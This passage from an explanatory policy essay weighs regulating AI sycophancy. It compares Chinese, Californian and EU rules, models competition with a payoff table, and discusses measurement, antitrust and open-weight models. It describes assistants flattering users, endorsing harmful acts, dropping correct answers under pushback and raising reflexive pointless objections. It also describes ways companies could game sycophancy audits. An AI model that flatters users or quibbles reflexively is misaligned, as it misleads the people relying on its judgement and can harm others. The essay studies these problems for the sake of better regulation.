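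Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue that the key concepts still need better definitions. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (roughly, "Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it"), they propose combining a general definition with a list of examples, and adding a risk test before launch.

### Rules about something else

Much of the regulation that people cite in discussions of sycophancy concerns other problems. As enacted, California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell people they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not prohibit a chatbot from agreeing with someone who is wrong. The European Union's AI Act bans deliberately manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it does not mention sycophancy,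 and the ban would be hard to apply to flattery that nobody at the company intended.

| | Attorneys general's letter | China's rules | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattery** | Tests, audits, published results | No "excessively catering to users" | – |
| **Disclosure** | Permanent warning about harmful outputs | Notice that users are talking to an AI | Notice where users might be misled |
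| **Minors** | No encouragement of self-harm, drug use or secrecy; replies suited to age | No virtual partners or family members; parental controls | Reminders to take a break every three hours |
| **Self-harm** | Published procedure for reporting | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Procedure for suicidal thoughts |
| **Legal force** | None of its own | Orders to correct, suspension, fines | Lawsuits by people harmed |

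Rules requiring disclosure that a reply came from an AI are a poor substitute for rules on flattery. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read the same replies, but some were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, yet flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much.

Just Security has published a call for more proactive and comprehensive US federal regulation of AI companions. A government should be able to answer six objections before it acts on anything like the payoff table.

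### Is the market making flattery worse?

If competition were driving companies toward flattery, one might expect newer models to flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend between 2024 and 2026. But Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that the tendency to agree with users had grown worse, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). It was one of three weaknesses that had worsened, while nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them.

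Both findings could be right. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments that models raised in a first reply about a decision. A model could give balanced arguments in that reply and still abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

Even a flat trend in flattery would not refute the payoff table, because once both companies have chosen to be agreeable, neither gains by changing. Flattery could be just as stable in a market without the trap, however. Evidence that users don't want extra flattery does more to weaken the case for a rule, because it suggests that less business would move between companies than the table assumes. But companies would then also lose little by complying with a rule.

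### Adults who want support

Someone who has just lost a job may want encouragement tonight and criticism next week, and it is not obvious that a regulator should interfere. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own role, saying that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

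A rule could apply only to substance and leave tone alone. That could protect people's freedom to choose a supportive manner without also protecting false reassurance. An assistant can be as warm as the user likes and still mention that the business loses $36 on each customer. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, both versions of the chatbot were polite and empathic, but they gave different verdicts.

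Choice also requires that people know what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they had not knowingly traded accuracy for comfort. An adult who turns on a setting labelled "take my side" has made that trade knowingly, and a rule could reasonably allow such a setting. The objection remains strong for that person, but it is weaker when the flattery harms someone else, such as the sister who never gets an apology.

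### A measure that companies could game

Researchers do not agree on how to measure sycophancy. Iyer describes three studies from 2025 that each measured it differently. SycEval tested whether models changed their answers to mathematics and medical questions when a user disputed them. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements, and Rathje and colleagues ran experiments on political attitudes.

SycEval found sycophancy in 58% of interactions, ranging from 57% for ChatGPT to 62% for Gemini. But this figure includes "progressive" sycophancy, where a model gives way to a user who is right. A regulator that capped the combined figure would penalise models for accepting corrections.

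The measure that Cheng and colleagues propose for audits has a different weakness, because it leaves out neutral replies. Suppose a model endorses the user in 25 of 100 replies, declines to endorse them in 3 and is neutral in 72. Its score is 25/28, or 89%. If the company turned 22 of those endorsements into neutral replies, the score would fall to 3/6, or 50%, even though the model would raise no more objections than before. Since people often read neutral replies as approval, users might hardly notice the change.

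A company could also satisfy a crude standard by making its assistant quibble. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now raise small objections to correct claims, and wonders whether the companies' efforts to avoid sycophancy are the cause. This is one user's impression, but if assistants raise many pointless objections, people will learn to ignore the important ones too.

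Regulators can work with imperfect measures if they use two together. They could give an assistant 100 unsound plans and 100 sound ones, then report how many unsound plans it endorsed and how many sound ones it opposed. Reporting both numbers would reveal whether an assistant praises everything or quibbles with everything. Doctors similarly judge a medical test by both the cases it misses and its false alarms. The method doesn't cover personal conflicts, where people disagree about which conduct is sound.

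### Rivals who agree not to compete

The companies in the payoff table could escape the trap by all agreeing to be candid. Competition law in the United States and Europe restricts such agreements, because rivals who agree not to offer something customers want may be protecting themselves at customers' expense.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts could reject an honesty agreement for the same reason if companies justified it by arguing that competition would lead them to flatter people.

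The European Commission was more lenient in 1999 with washing-machine makers that accounted for over 90% of European sales. They had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models, and the Commission allowed it because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. AI companies would have a stronger case for an agreement on flattery if they could show a similar benefit, such as fewer costly mistakes by users, and if the agreement left them free to compete on tone, price and everything else.

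Neither case settles how a court would treat AI companies. The companies could avoid most of the risk if a legislature set the standard, since obeying a law is not an agreement between rivals. An independent organisation could also publish test results and let each company decide alone how to respond.

### Governments as judges of honesty

A government that can punish a company because its chatbot agrees with false opinions has to decide which opinions are false. China's rules show why this worries people. The article that forbids "excessively catering to users" also forbids content that violates socialist core values, promotes "historical nihilism" or spreads rumours. The American attorneys general do not intend anything like that, but their definition of delusional output includes anything false, so someone would have to decide what is false.

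A regulator can avoid much of this by testing for consistency instead of truth. It could ask an assistant the same policy question twice, posing as users with opposing views. If the answer shifts to match each user's views, the assistant is flattering at least one of them, and the regulator can tell this without knowing which side is right. Conlon and Schwardmann tested their 102 models similarly.

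A tester could extend this approach to quarrels by presenting one dispute as each sister might tell it and counting how often the assistant tells both that the other is to blame. Some inconsistency would be legitimate because the two accounts would contain different facts. An assistant that gave everyone the same wrong answer would also pass, so consistency alone is not enough. Still, testing for consistency is a much narrower power than deciding what counts as honest, and it would catch a good deal of flattery.

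### Open-weight and foreign models

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and instruct it to agree with everything. Rules may also be hard to apply to foreign services. Latham & Watkins think China's rules probably do not apply to offshore providers, and an American rule would be hard to enforce against a developer with no American office.

Open-weight models aren't necessarily more flattering. Seven of the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, including both Qwen, the least willing to endorse harmful acts, and DeepSeek, the most willing. Most people also use a large company's app rather than run a model themselves. A rule that covered only those apps could still help, as long as the share of users who left for unregulated products stayed below the break-even churn share set out at the start.

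Governments can sometimes regulate foreign apps through the app stores that distribute them. China requires app stores to check that a companion service has completed its safety assessment and to act against services that break the rules, for example by removing them. These rules would not stop someone from running a model on a laptop, but people who do that have usually made some effort to get the assistant they want.

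### Four forms of norm

An honesty norm could be anything from a published score to a legal limit, and the differences matter more than whether it is voluntary.

Publishing test results is the lightest option. It changes companies' payoffs if buyers use the results to find accurate assistants, because a company that flatters then loses business. Employers might use them this way, but individuals might ignore the scores or even use them to find the most agreeable product, which would send more business to companies that flatter. Whatever users do, monthly results would also weaken the temptation to start flattering, because a company would expect its rivals to notice and follow.

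Cheng and colleagues propose *behavioural audits* before release, in which an examiner would measure how often a model flatters people and how likely it is to reinforce harmful views of themselves. An audit could keep a flattering model off the market if it had a pass mark, but otherwise it would be little more than an early publication of test results. To be effective, audits would also have to cover major updates and include spot checks after release. OpenAI's worst episode came from an update to a model already in use, which an audit of only new models would have missed. The company's first remedy was to edit the system prompt over a weekend, and a company could also undo a good audit result by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

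A *minimum standard* would limit flattery by every company. If all companies obeyed it, the only outcome left in the table would be the one where neither company is agreeable and each gets $50 million. To deter violations, the expected penalty would have to exceed the $7 million a month that flattery earns. The fines in the Chinese rules would be far too small, but the power to suspend a service might be enough.

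The level of the standard matters as much as the penalty. A limit slightly above what default assistants do today would ban something that few users seem to want. It would prevent a repeat of April 2025 but leave the companies in the bottom right of the table where they are. Moving them would require a limit stricter than current practice. Companies would fight that limit hardest, and a bad measure would do the most damage at that level.

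The remaining form is a candid default that users can change, which reduces the number of people who leave. Suppose half of the $15 million that would have gone to the agreeable rival stays because those users find the agreeable setting and turn it on. Only $7.5 million then moves, which is less than the $8 million cost of flattery. Against a candid rival, a company would earn $50 million with a candid default and $49.5 million with an agreeable one. Against an agreeable rival, it would earn $42.5 million with a candid default and $42 million with an agreeable one. The candid default earns $0.5 million more in both cases.

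This calculation assumes that the company faces no trouble for flattery that users requested, which may not be true. It also assumes that the company does not steer users toward the setting. If ChatGPT offered to "be more supportive" whenever it disagreed with a user, the default would have little effect. A rule could require a neutral description of the choice and forbid such prompts. It would also have to distinguish this setting from personality presets like ChatGPT's, which may change only the tone.

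| | Does it change the payoff table? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published test results** | Yes, if buyers want accuracy or companies watch each other | People use the scores to find flattery |
| **Audits before release** | Only with a pass mark | Updates and system prompts changed afterwards |
| **Minimum standard** | Yes, if it is stricter than today's defaults and the penalty exceeds the gain | A poor measure, weak fines |
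| **Candid default that users can change** | Yes, if enough would-be leavers use the setting instead | Prompts that steer people to the agreeable setting |

The changeable default would require the least from regulators, since it leaves adults free to choose and doesn't depend on agreement between rivals. It may not need a rule at all. If the invented figures are roughly right, a company could adopt it alone and still end up slightly better off, and it could test this on new users before changing anything for existing users.
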